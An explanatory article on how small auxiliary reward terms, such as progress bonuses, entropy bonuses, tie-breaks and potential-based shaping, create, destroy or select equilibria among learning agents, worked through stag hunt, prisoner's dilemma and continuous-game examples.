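# How small added reward terms change the equilibria that learning agents reach

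## Games, learning agents and added reward terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called its reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. The designer decides what earns reward, and often adds further rewards and penalties to a main objective such as winning a game or answering a question correctly. These might include a reward for progress towards the goal or a deduction for taking too long. Each addition is called an auxiliary reward term and consists of a coefficient multiplied by a signal. The signal measures some feature of the agent's behaviour, and the coefficient sets how strongly that feature counts. For example, the Go program KataGo learned from games against itself, with a main reward for winning and an auxiliary term for the score margin. According to *Accelerating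 Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the coefficient on the margin started at 0.5 and dropped to 0.4 after the first two days of training.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment. The best behavior for each agent depends on what the others do, and the group may have more than one stable way of behaving. A small added reward term can determine which of these the group reaches, or it can make no difference. A few ideas from game theory help distinguish the two cases.

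### Games and equilibria

A game consists of agents, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing its action, and it may involve chance. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) translates these terms into those of reinforcement learning: a payoff is a reward, a strategy is a policy, and a game played once is an environment with a single state and a single step.

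A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Garrido-Merchán describes it, for learning agents, as a point where one more step of improvement by any single agent changes nothing while the others stay fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both agents would be better off cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent's own interest leads to an outcome worse for all.

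Some equilibria withstand larger changes in payoffs than others. The deviation gap is the smallest loss an agent would suffer by switching away from an equilibrium while the others stay put. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual defection sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0, so the gap there is 1. A gap of zero means an agent could switch and get the same payoff, in which case even a minute change in payoffs can create or destroy an equilibrium.

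The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, while the stag hunt has two pure-strategy equilibria. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, took the game from a story by Rousseau. Each of two people either hunts a stag or goes after something smaller that one person can get alone (a hare for Skyrms, foraging in other versions). Hunting together pays 4 each, hunting alone pays 0, and foraging pays 3 whatever the other person does. Hunting is better by 1 if the other person hunts, and foraging is better by 3 if the other person forages. Both people hunting and both people foraging are therefore equilibria, with deviation gaps of 1 and 3 respectively. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a 20-round stag hunt with these payoffs to test learning algorithms.

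Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium a group reaches when a game has several. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not determine this. Both players prefer the outcome in which they both hunt, which is worth 4 to each. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt or forage expects only 2 from hunting and is certain to get 3 from foraging.

### How agents learn, and why they disturb one another

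*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes learning by a single agent as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, usually by a small step, to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. Before training, the policy is often close to random.

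Many algorithms update the policy by comparing each attempt's score with a baseline, such as the average score of other attempts. The difference is called the advantage. The update makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A reward that every attempt receives equally raises the baseline by the same amount as each score, so it doesn't change the advantage.

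Learning becomes less orderly with several agents because each agent's reward depends on everyone's actions. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should learn to play paper. But A is learning too, and once it moves away from rock, paper is no longer the right response. B's environment has changed even though the rules of the game are the same. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other agents as part of a fixed environment is correct only while their policies are frozen.

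In a stag hunt, the more agents hunt, the higher the reward for hunting and the more agents learn to hunt. The same goes for foraging. The equilibrium that agents reach therefore depends heavily on where they start. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, mapped the basins for two agents in a stag hunt by starting them from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of initial policies. Under policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts action probabilities in the direction of higher expected reward, the pair reached joint hunting from 27.0% of the starts, with the same game and algorithm in every run.

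### The usual auxiliary terms

Six kinds of auxiliary term recur, with coefficients ranging from about a hundredth of the main reward's weight to its full weight.

- A progress bonus pays for steps towards a goal that agents would rarely reach by chance. In Overcooked, a cooking game for studying coordination, two cooks earn 20 for each soup they deliver. The training setup in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds 3 for putting a potato in a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a finished soup. One of each comes to 11, more than half the main reward. Shcherbinin and colleagues report that without such bonuses a standard algorithm could not learn one of the Overcooked kitchens within a million steps. Designers commonly shrink the bonus as training goes on, as *CooT* (2025) explains, until only the delivery counts.
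- A time or length penalty makes slow or long solutions worth less. One scheme for language models in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives a correct answer 1 minus a coefficient times a number between 0 and 1, which grows with the answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same question. At average length that number is 0.5, so with a coefficient of 0.1 the answer earns 0.95.
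- A tie-break decides between actions that are otherwise equally good. It can be a rule: Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, have their agents take whichever of the tied actions comes first in a fixed order. It can also be a payoff. A reward that depends only on correctness gives a language model no reason to prefer a short correct answer to a long one, so the method in *ExpThink* (2026) pays less for correct answers that run long.
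- An entropy bonus rewards acting randomly, which keeps agents exploring. Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and about 0.69 for an even choice between two actions. Shcherbinin and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 in their experiments with neural networks, which makes the bonus at most 0.007 per two-way decision.
- A bonus for others' welfare counts part of another agent's reward as one's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, so that α = 0 is selfish and α = 0.5 weighs the two equally. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) starts from a similar formula with a separate weight for each reward.
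- A format reward pays a language model for laying out its answer as instructed. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) a correct answer earns 1.0 and good formatting another 0.1, so a wrong but tidy answer still collects 0.1. The coefficient need not be small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports equal weights for accuracy and format in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

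### A bonus of 0.1 in the stag hunt

Suppose a large population plays the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0. Its members meet at random in pairs and gradually switch to whichever action has been earning more. If a share *x* of the population hunts, a hunter meets another hunter with probability *x* and earns 4*x* on average, while a forager always earns 3. Hunting earns more only if 4*x* > 3, that is, if more than 75% of the population hunts. Above that threshold hunting spreads until everyone hunts, and below it hunting dies out.

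Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for hunting, given whether or not the hunt succeeds. Hunting then yields 4*x* + 0.1, which exceeds 3 when *x* is above 72.5%.

| Hunters at the start | Hunting pays, no bonus | Hunting pays, with bonus | Foraging pays | Outcome, no bonus | Outcome, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.40 | 2.50 | 3 | all forage | all forage |
| 74% | 2.96 | 3.06 | 3 | all forage | all hunt |
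| 80% | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3 | all hunt | all hunt |

For the population that starts at 74%, the bonus reverses the outcome. Its members end up with 4.1 each instead of 3, a gain eleven times the size of the bonus. The bonus is too small to change where the population that starts at 60% ends up. A coefficient's switching threshold is the value at which the usual outcome of learning changes. Here it is 3 − 4*x*, which gives 0.04 for a start at 74%, 0.6 for a start at 60%, and 3 for a population with no hunters.

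The bonus neither creates nor removes an equilibrium, but it changes the deviation gaps from 1 and 3 to 1.1 and 2.9. This moves the boundary between the two basins by 2.5 percentage points, and only populations that start between the old and new boundaries reach a different equilibrium. If all starting shares were equally likely, that would be one population in forty. A designer who averages over many starts will therefore see a small effect, even though the bonus completely changes the outcome for those populations.

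The boundary lies at the deviation gap of the foraging equilibrium divided by the sum of both equilibria's gaps, here 3/(3 + 1), so it is sensitive to payoffs that nobody receives once the group has settled. Garrido-Merchán uses a stag hunt in which a failed hunt pays 1 instead of 0. Both equilibria pay the same as before, but the boundary falls from 75% to about 67%.

A bonus for others' welfare moves the same boundary. With these payoffs, putting a weight of α on the partner's reward has exactly the same effect as a hunting bonus of 3α, so a weight of 0.1 lowers the boundary to 67.5%. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any stag hunt, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either player gives more weight to the other's reward.

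A single boundary is a simplification that suits large populations. With two learners, each has its own estimate of how likely the other is to hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer show that the pair ends up hunting if both estimates start above the boundary and foraging if both start below it. If they start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. With the boundary at 75% and all pairs of estimates equally likely, about 6% of pairs are certain to hunt, 56% are certain to forage, and the remaining 38% start on opposite sides.

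### Three meanings of "tiny"

A designer who calls an added reward term small may be comparing it with the payoff range, the deviation gap, or the signal that drives the training update. A term can be small by one comparison and large by another, so the interpretation of much of the evidence on small reward terms depends on which comparison is meant.

The payoff range is the easiest to compute. Payoffs in the stag hunt run from 0 to 4, so a bonus of 0.1 is 2.5% of the range. That percentage is a poor guide to the bonus's effect, because it is the same for the population at 74%, where the bonus changes which equilibrium the population reaches, and for the one at 60%, where it doesn't.

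An equilibrium survives if the bonus is smaller than the deviation gap. The gap that protects foraging is 3, thirty times the bonus of 0.1, so a designer would need a bonus of more than 3 to remove the foraging equilibrium. Where the gap is zero, even a tiny bonus can remove the equilibrium. But even when an equilibrium survives, groups that used to reach it can stop doing so, as happened with foraging when the population was at 74%.

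A learning agent responds to the difference between the current rewards of its options. When 74% of the population are hunters, hunting earns only 0.04 less than foraging. A bonus of 0.1 for hunting is two and a half times that difference, so it makes hunting the better option. When 60% are hunters, hunting earns 0.6 less, and the same bonus makes up only a sixth of the shortfall.

The same thing happens when a language model learns from several attempts at one question. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the model Metis-1.6, analyses a reward that gives 1 to correct answers no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 to longer correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. If half of the correct answers count as short, the group average is 0.75 times the share of correct answers. Once that share passes two thirds, the average exceeds 0.5, so long correct answers fall below it and training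 starts to make them less likely. If the deduction for length were only 0.01 and every answer in the group were correct, the reward for correctness would be the same for all of them and would cancel. The length term would then supply the whole update, however small its coefficient. Some training methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), magnify such differences by dividing each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that this division tilts training towards questions on which the rewards hardly vary.

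## When a small payoff change creates or destroys an equilibrium

Whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends only on the payoffs, not on how the agents learn. A designer can therefore calculate before training how large an added reward term must be to create or destroy an equilibrium.

### How much change an equilibrium can absorb

Suppose a game with finitely many agents and actions has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each agent plays a single action instead of mixing several at random. Let its deviation gap be *m*, so that an agent who leaves alone loses at least *m*. The equilibrium survives if every payoff in the game changes by less than *m*/2, in any direction. Even if the payoff for staying falls and the payoff for leaving rises, the two changes add up to less than *m*, so an agent who leaves still loses something. Balcan and Braverman (2018) use the same step in *Nash Equilibria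 in Perturbation Resilient Games*, where moving each payoff by up to ε can change the difference between two payoffs by up to 2ε. *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games* (2026) gives a version for large populations.

In the stag hunt, where the gaps are 1 and 3, joint hunting remains a strict equilibrium if each payoff changes by less than 0.5, and joint foraging remains one if each changes by less than 1.5. The limit of 0.5 is exact because a hunter loses nothing by switching to foraging if the reward for a joint hunt drops from 4 to 3.5 and the reward for foraging rises from 3 to 3.5.

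Most auxiliary terms affect payoff differences less than this worst case because they shift all payoffs in the same direction. If the signal lies between 0 and 1, a bonus with coefficient *c* adds between 0 and *c* to each payoff. The difference between two payoffs then changes by at most *c*, so the equilibrium survives whenever *c* is below *m*, twice the limit the general rule gives. These comparisons use total payoffs over the whole game. A time penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 2 over 200 steps, which is more than a payoff gap of 1.

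A similar bound limits which new equilibria can appear. If an agent gains *g* by leaving an outcome, changes of less than *g*/2 cannot turn that outcome into an equilibrium. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) applies the idea to a whole game. Changes that are small relative to the smallest nonzero payoff gap preserve every strict preference and can only break ties. In a finite game without ties, a small enough term therefore does not change the set of pure equilibria.

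### What happens at a tie

Suppose ten agents stand in a circle and each can help the next one. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it receives help and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of whether it helps. No agent can gain by changing its own action, so all 1,024 patterns of helping are equilibria, with total rewards ranging from 0 to 10.

A penalty of 0.001 for helping makes not helping better whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is that nobody helps. With a bonus of 0.001 instead, the only equilibrium is that everybody helps. Only the sign of the term matters, so a penalty or bonus of a millionth would have the same effect.

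The equilibrium that remains after adding the bonus has a deviation gap of only 0.001, so a penalty of 0.002 on the same action would reverse the result. A designer who relies on a tie-break has to check every other reward term that affects the same choice. For example, if helping takes one extra step, even a mild time penalty could outweigh the bonus.

A single vote rarely changes the winner of an election, so voters usually get the same payoff however they vote. As *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) explains, almost any result is therefore an equilibrium, even one in which all voters choose the candidate they like least. A negligible reward for voting truthfully removes many of these equilibria, including that one, and sometimes leaves no pure equilibrium at all. But if truthful voting puts the winner at least two votes ahead, it is an equilibrium with or without the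 reward. If there is instead a small penalty for voting, typically all but one voter abstain in equilibrium.

The reward for truthfulness also affects winning margins. According to *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014), voters who cannot change the result go back to voting for their true favourite. A candidate who wins through strategic votes therefore gets just enough votes to win.

A designer can also create a tie by setting a coefficient exactly at a threshold. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) describe an agency that pays 1 to applicants who report a low type and 2 to those who report a high type. The agency audits a share *p* of the high reports, and a liar who is audited loses 4. A low-type applicant gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, so the two payoffs are equal at *p* = 1/4. Below that rate all low types lie, above it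 they all tell the truth, and at exactly 1/4 any mix of lying and truth-telling is an equilibrium.

At an audit rate of 1/4, the agency's payoff is 1/4 if the low types lie and 15/8 if they are honest. Das and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency, so the agency gets 1/4 at this rate but almost 15/8 at a rate just above it. No audit rate is optimal, because the agency can always improve on a rate above 1/4 by moving closer to 1/4, but a small margin above 1/4 lowers the payoff only slightly below 15/8.

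### Why an equilibrium can vanish

In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own strategy, though an agent may be indifferent between staying and switching. Suppose an outcome is an equilibrium when the coefficient on an added reward term is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on towards zero. At each of these values, an agent's loss from switching is zero or more. The loss changes continuously with the coefficient, so it is also zero or more when the coefficient is zero, and the outcome is still an equilibrium.

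If an agent loses nothing by leaving an equilibrium when the coefficient on the added reward term is zero, even a tiny coefficient can make leaving profitable. This is how a cost of 0.001 removes the equilibrium in which everybody helps.

*Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (Feinstein, 2020) gives an example in which a small payoff change can create or destroy an equilibrium. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The second player does best by copying the first, and the first does best by choosing *x* times the second's number, capped at 1. When *x* is below 1, the only equilibrium is that both choose 0. When *x* is above 1, both choosing 0 and both choosing 1 are equilibria. When *x* is exactly 1, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium, including pairs such as (0.5, 0.5) that are not equilibria at any other value of *x*.

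A tiny reward term can remove such an equilibrium and still give agents almost no reason to leave it. At *x* = 0.99, the first player's best reply to 0.5 is 0.495, and choosing 0.5 instead lowers that player's payoff by only 0.000025. Feinstein proves that the full set of equilibria reappears in the limit if one also counts approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. How fast agents leave the old equilibrium depends on the learning process.

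For two-player games, Balcan and Braverman prove that changing each payoff by at most ε can turn an outcome into an equilibrium if and only if every action a player uses in that outcome has a payoff within 2ε of the player's best available action. They call a game stable if all these approximate equilibria lie close to equilibria of the original game.

One example resembles a stag hunt with several meeting places. Each player can stay at home for a payoff of 1/2 or go to one of the places, which pays 1 if the other player is there and 0 if not. Balcan and Braverman's bounds imply that if each payoff changes by at most 0.01, every equilibrium of the new game is within 0.04 of an old one, where distance is the amount of probability a player moves between actions. The game has many equilibria that are far apart, and the bounds do not determine which one the players will reach.

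### Games in which a small bonus does little

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 has no ties. Suppose a designer adds a bonus *b* for cooperating. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + *b* and defecting earns 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns *b* and defecting earns 1.

| Bonus | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
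| below 1 | defect | defect | both defect |
| between 1 and 2 | defect | cooperate | one cooperates, one defects |
| above 2 | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate |

A bonus of 0.1 or 0.9 doesn't change the equilibrium. A bonus of 1.5 destroys the mutual defection equilibrium but doesn't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Instead, there are two equilibria in which one agent exploits the other. Cooperation becomes dominant, meaning better whatever the other agent does, only when the bonus exceeds 2, which is 40% of the payoff range.

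Repetition makes the game somewhat more sensitive to small payoff changes. Suppose the agents play indefinitely and value a reward in the next round at δ times the same reward now. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is 0.50 or more.

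A bonus of 0.1 for each act of cooperation raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.1, which lowers the required δ to (5 − 3.1)/(5 − 1) = 0.475. The bonus therefore creates a cooperative equilibrium for agents whose δ lies between 0.475 and 0.50. That equilibrium already existed for more patient agents, and this form of punishment still can't sustain it for less patient ones. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium in every case.

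Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Each player is then indifferent between the two actions, so the deviation gap is zero, yet a small bonus moves the equilibrium rather than eliminating it.

Suppose the matching player receives a bonus *b* for playing heads, and the opponent plays heads with probability *q*. Heads then earns the matcher 2*q* − 1 + *b* on average, and tails earns 1 − 2*q*. The matcher mixes only if these are equal, which requires *q* = 1/2 − *b*/4. With a bonus of 0.1, the opponent plays heads 47.5% of the time instead of 50%. The matcher still plays heads half the time, because that keeps the opponent indifferent. A designer who wanted more heads from the matcher would see no change at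 equilibrium until the bonus reached 2.

*Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) calls an equilibrium payoff-robust if every slightly changed game has an equilibrium close to it. The paper proves that symmetric equilibria in which agents use all their actions are payoff-robust if a certain matrix of derivatives is nonsingular. When the matrix is nonsingular, the equilibrium does not lie on a continuous line of others. The costless-help game fails this kind of condition because every mixture of helping and not helping is an equilibrium.

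### Actions on a continuous scale

Agents often choose a continuous quantity, such as a price or a speed, rather than an item from a short list. The *m*/2 rule doesn't help in these games because an agent can always deviate by a tiny amount at a tiny loss, so the deviation gap is zero at every equilibrium. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that an arbitrarily small change to one player's payoffs can destroy any equilibrium of such a game, and notes that this cannot happen in finite games.

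The construction puts a narrow dent in the payoff at the equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses *x* between 0 and 1 and receives a payoff of *x*, so the best choice is 1. Subtracting ε·exp(2(*x* − 1)/ε) changes the payoff by at most ε. A smaller ε makes the dent shallower but also narrower, so the slope of the subtracted term at *x* = 1 is always 2. The payoff's slope there therefore changes from 1 to −1, and the player does better by choosing a slightly smaller *x*.

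A small payoff change can destroy an equilibrium while moving the player's best choice only slightly. With ε = 0.01, the new best choice is about 0.9965. The exact point is no longer an equilibrium, but a designer who only needs the outcome to stay nearby loses very little.

Lotidis and colleagues conclude that for continuous actions, one should measure the size of a change by how much it alters the slopes of the payoffs. They then prove that the equilibria that stay exactly where they are under every sufficiently small change are those where each possible move away lowers the mover's payoff at some minimum rate per unit of distance. This is possible only at a sharp corner of the set of available actions. The choice *x* = 1 in the example is such a corner, and it survives any change in slope of less than 1. A peak in the middle of the range has slope zero, so even a slight change in slope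 there moves it.

Pure equilibria with a positive deviation gap in finite games also meet the condition, because a pure strategy is a corner of the set of mixed strategies. According to Lotidis and colleagues, corner equilibria also exist in nearly all instances of several other classes of game, including certain traffic-routing games and Markov potential games. Markov potential games are used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and in them a single function tracks every agent's incentive to deviate.

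The shape of an added term therefore matters as much as its size. A bonus of 0.01*x* has a slope of 0.01 everywhere, but a bonus that rewards hitting a target by climbing from 0 to 0.01 within a thousandth of the range has a slope of 10 in that interval.

A small change to one player's cost can eliminate a whole line of equilibria. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) describes two neighbours, Betty and Sue, who heat adjoining rooms. Each minimizes her costs by setting the same temperature as the other, so every pair of equal temperatures is an equilibrium. Adding ε times Betty's temperature to her cost makes her want to be ε below Sue, while Sue still wants to match Betty. They cannot both get what they want, so no equilibrium remains, however small ε is.

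That result depends on temperatures having no limits. If the thermostats had minimum and maximum settings, the only equilibrium would be both neighbours at the minimum when ε is positive, and both at the maximum when it is negative. As when helping doesn't lower the helper's own reward, the sign of a negligible term would determine the outcome.

A designer can use the same fragility on purpose. Ratliff and colleagues add a penalty to each neighbour's cost, equal to *a*/2 times the squared distance from a target temperature. For any positive *a*, the only equilibrium is for both neighbours to choose the target. They also show that the line of equilibria is a special case. An equilibrium moves only slightly under small, smooth changes in costs if it satisfies a nondegeneracy condition, which guarantees that no other equilibria are right next to it.

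### Changing one side of a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's minimax strategy is the mix of actions that minimizes its worst-case loss. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, study a penalty with coefficient μ that discourages a player from concentrating on a few actions, much as an entropy bonus does. Applying the penalty to both players generally shifts the equilibrium for every positive μ, but if only one player receives it, that player's minimax strategy stays exactly the same as long as μ is below a threshold that depends on the game.

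The example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one of the three kinds of win counts for 3 instead of 1. The minimax strategy plays the three actions with probabilities 20%, 60% and 20%. The penalty favours equal probabilities, but when it applies to only one player, it does not change that player's strategy for any μ below 2.5. If a player moves away from its minimax strategy, its worst-case loss rises linearly, by at least α per unit of distance. The slope of the penalty is at most μ, so when μ is below α, moving away adds more to the player's loss than it takes off the penalty.

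The penalty does change the game as a whole. Solving the equations for this example shows that the opponent, who receives no penalty, changes its strategy from 20%, 60% and 20% to 28%, 60% and 12% when μ is 1. In matching pennies, too, the added term changes the behaviour of the player who does not receive it. Abe and colleagues want one player's strategy, so the opponent's shift does not matter for their purpose, but a designer who deploys both agents would have to allow for it.

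### How much reward it takes to resolve a social dilemma

A designer can also redistribute existing rewards without adding any. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask for the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest going to the others, for cooperation to become dominant. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent 1 and cooperating gives the other agent 3. An agent that keeps a share *s* of its own reward gains *s* by defecting, but loses its share of the other agent's 3, which is 3(1 − *s*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *s* is 3/4 or less, so each agent has to hand over at least a quarter of its reward.

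In Willis and colleagues' versions of the stag hunt and of Chicken, a game in which each player would rather the other gave way, agents can keep at most 2/3 of their rewards. The same calculation gives a maximum of 60% for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The share that agents must give away is small only when the temptation to defect is small. If defecting gained an agent 0.1 instead of 1 in Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, agents could keep about 97%.

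Larger groups can make the dilemma much harder to resolve. The next table uses Willis and colleagues' formulas, with the same temptation of 1 and total benefit of 3 from each act of cooperation.

| Agents | Share kept if cooperation benefits all others equally | Share kept if it benefits one other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 75% |

When cooperation benefits everyone, each of the other agents receives a small share of the 3 and has little to give back. If it benefits only one agent, that agent alone can compensate the cooperator, regardless of group size. Agents can keep 75% only if their transfers go to the right agent. If three agents divide the transfers equally among themselves, they can keep only 60%, even when each affects just one other.

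Agents have to give away this much of their reward partly because dominance is a strict standard. An older measure, the selfishness level, requires only that the best outcome for the group be an equilibrium. Joint hunting in the stag hunt meets that standard with no transfer. Willis and colleagues prefer dominance because a game can have several good equilibria, and agents may fail to coordinate on one. In one of their three-player games, the group does best when exactly two players cooperate, which can happen in three ways. If each player keeps 3/5 of its reward, all three outcomes are equilibria, but the payoffs don't favour any one of them. To make a chosen outcome dominant, the players can keep no more than 3/11.

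## Shaping rewards that keep the equilibria but change which one is reached

Potential-based shaping can change which equilibrium the agents in a game reach, but it does not create or destroy any equilibria, however large its coefficient. Most other auxiliary terms create or destroy an equilibrium once their coefficient is large enough. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state of the environment a score, called its potential, and an agent gains or loses reward as the score changes from one state to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the method in 1999 for a single learning agent.

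### How the terms cancel

When an agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it waits. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent is walking to a goal. The start has potential 1, the halfway point 2, and the goal, where the episode ends, 0.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
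|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.8 | −2 | none | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 |
| Wait one step, then walk | −0.1 | 0.8 | −2 | −0.1 + 0.72 − 1.62 = −1 |

The agent earns 0.8 for reaching the halfway point and loses more than that on the last step. The shaping rewards on each route add up to −1, the negative of the starting state's potential.

The same happens on any route, because arriving in a state adds its potential to the total and leaving subtracts it with the same discount. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The last state contributes nothing if its potential is zero. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term toward zero as long as the potentials are bounded. An agent therefore cannot collect extra reward by repeating a loop, as it can with many progress bonuses.

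If the strategies of all the other agents are fixed, shaping adds the same constant to the remaining agent's total reward whatever strategy it chooses. Its best strategy therefore stays the same, as does the loss from switching to another. This applies to every agent, so the equilibria and their deviation gaps do not change, even if agents have different potentials or some have none.

### What other terms can do

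Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged in games where agents move through a series of states and one agent's gain need not be another's loss. They also proved that any term that depends only on the current and next states but is not potential-based changes the equilibrium in at least one game.

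The proof constructs such a game. One agent can go straight to the end or pass through a side room first, and the other agents' actions have no effect. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.01 for entering the side room and never subtracts it later. If the main reward is 0.005 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the agent prefers the direct route by 0.005 without the bonus and the detour by 0.005 with it. This works for a bonus of any size, because the main reward for the direct route can always be set to half the bonus.

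The converse still allows other terms to be harmless in particular games. The game in the proof has a deviation gap of half the bonus, and a bonus smaller than that gap would have left the agent on the direct route. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the converse only rules out a guarantee for all environments at once.

Terms that depend on the whole history of an episode can also leave the equilibria unchanged. Bahrpeyma describes a method that gives an agent a bonus for exploring and deducts it before the episode ends, adjusted for discounting. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 1.69 five steps later. The discounted total of the added rewards is then zero on every route.

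### How shaping changes the outcome

Agents still have to find an equilibrium by learning, and potential-based shaping affects how they learn. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) analyses this for Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates of the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the action it took towards the reward just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the new state.

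Devlin and Kudenko proved that a shaped agent learns exactly like an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by the potential of each state. In the update, γΦ(*s*′) adds the new state's potential to the estimate for that state, and −Φ(*s*) does the same for the old state. A single Q-learning agent that explores enough finds the best strategy from any initial estimates, so the potentials affect only how long it takes. When several agents learn together, different initial estimates can lie in a different basin of attraction and so lead to a different equilibrium.

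Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game with two agents that share all rewards. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky state. In the risky state, each agent picks one of two actions, and they earn 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Agent 1 gains from taking the risk only if the chance of matching is above 95%. Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria, the safe branch and the two ways of matching. Strictly, the safe branch is an equilibrium only if agent 2 would pick each action at least 5% of the time in the risky state. Otherwise agent 1 could gain by entering the risky state and matching agent 2's more likely action.

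One set of potentials encouraged matching by assigning 5 to the start state, 10 to the risky state, 15 to the state after a match and 0 elsewhere. Another encouraged mismatching by moving the 15 to the state after a mismatch. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

- Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time.
- With the potentials that encouraged matching, they did so 100% of the time. After only 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than unshaped agents ever became.
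- With the potentials that encouraged mismatching, they never learned to match and settled on the safe branch instead. They got there after 10,000 episodes, whereas unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle.

The misleading potentials did not make the agents settle on mismatching, because mismatching was not an equilibrium. Other agents did learn to mismatch when Devlin and Kudenko gave them ordinary bonuses of 5 for entering the start, 10 for the risky state and 30 for the state after a mismatch. Excluding the 5 that every route earns, a mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe branch.

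The potentials in this experiment were about as large as the payoffs, so the results don't show that tiny potentials can redirect learning. A potential of 0.01 changes the initial estimates by only 0.01. That change could matter while an agent's estimates are nearly equal, for instance before it finds its first reward, but larger rewards would soon outweigh it.

Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence holds for agents that store estimates in a table and choose actions by comparing those estimates within a state. Agents that use neural networks can behave differently. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential function improved learning in neural networks, although in theory this changes every total by the same amount.

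### Gifts that disappear at equilibrium

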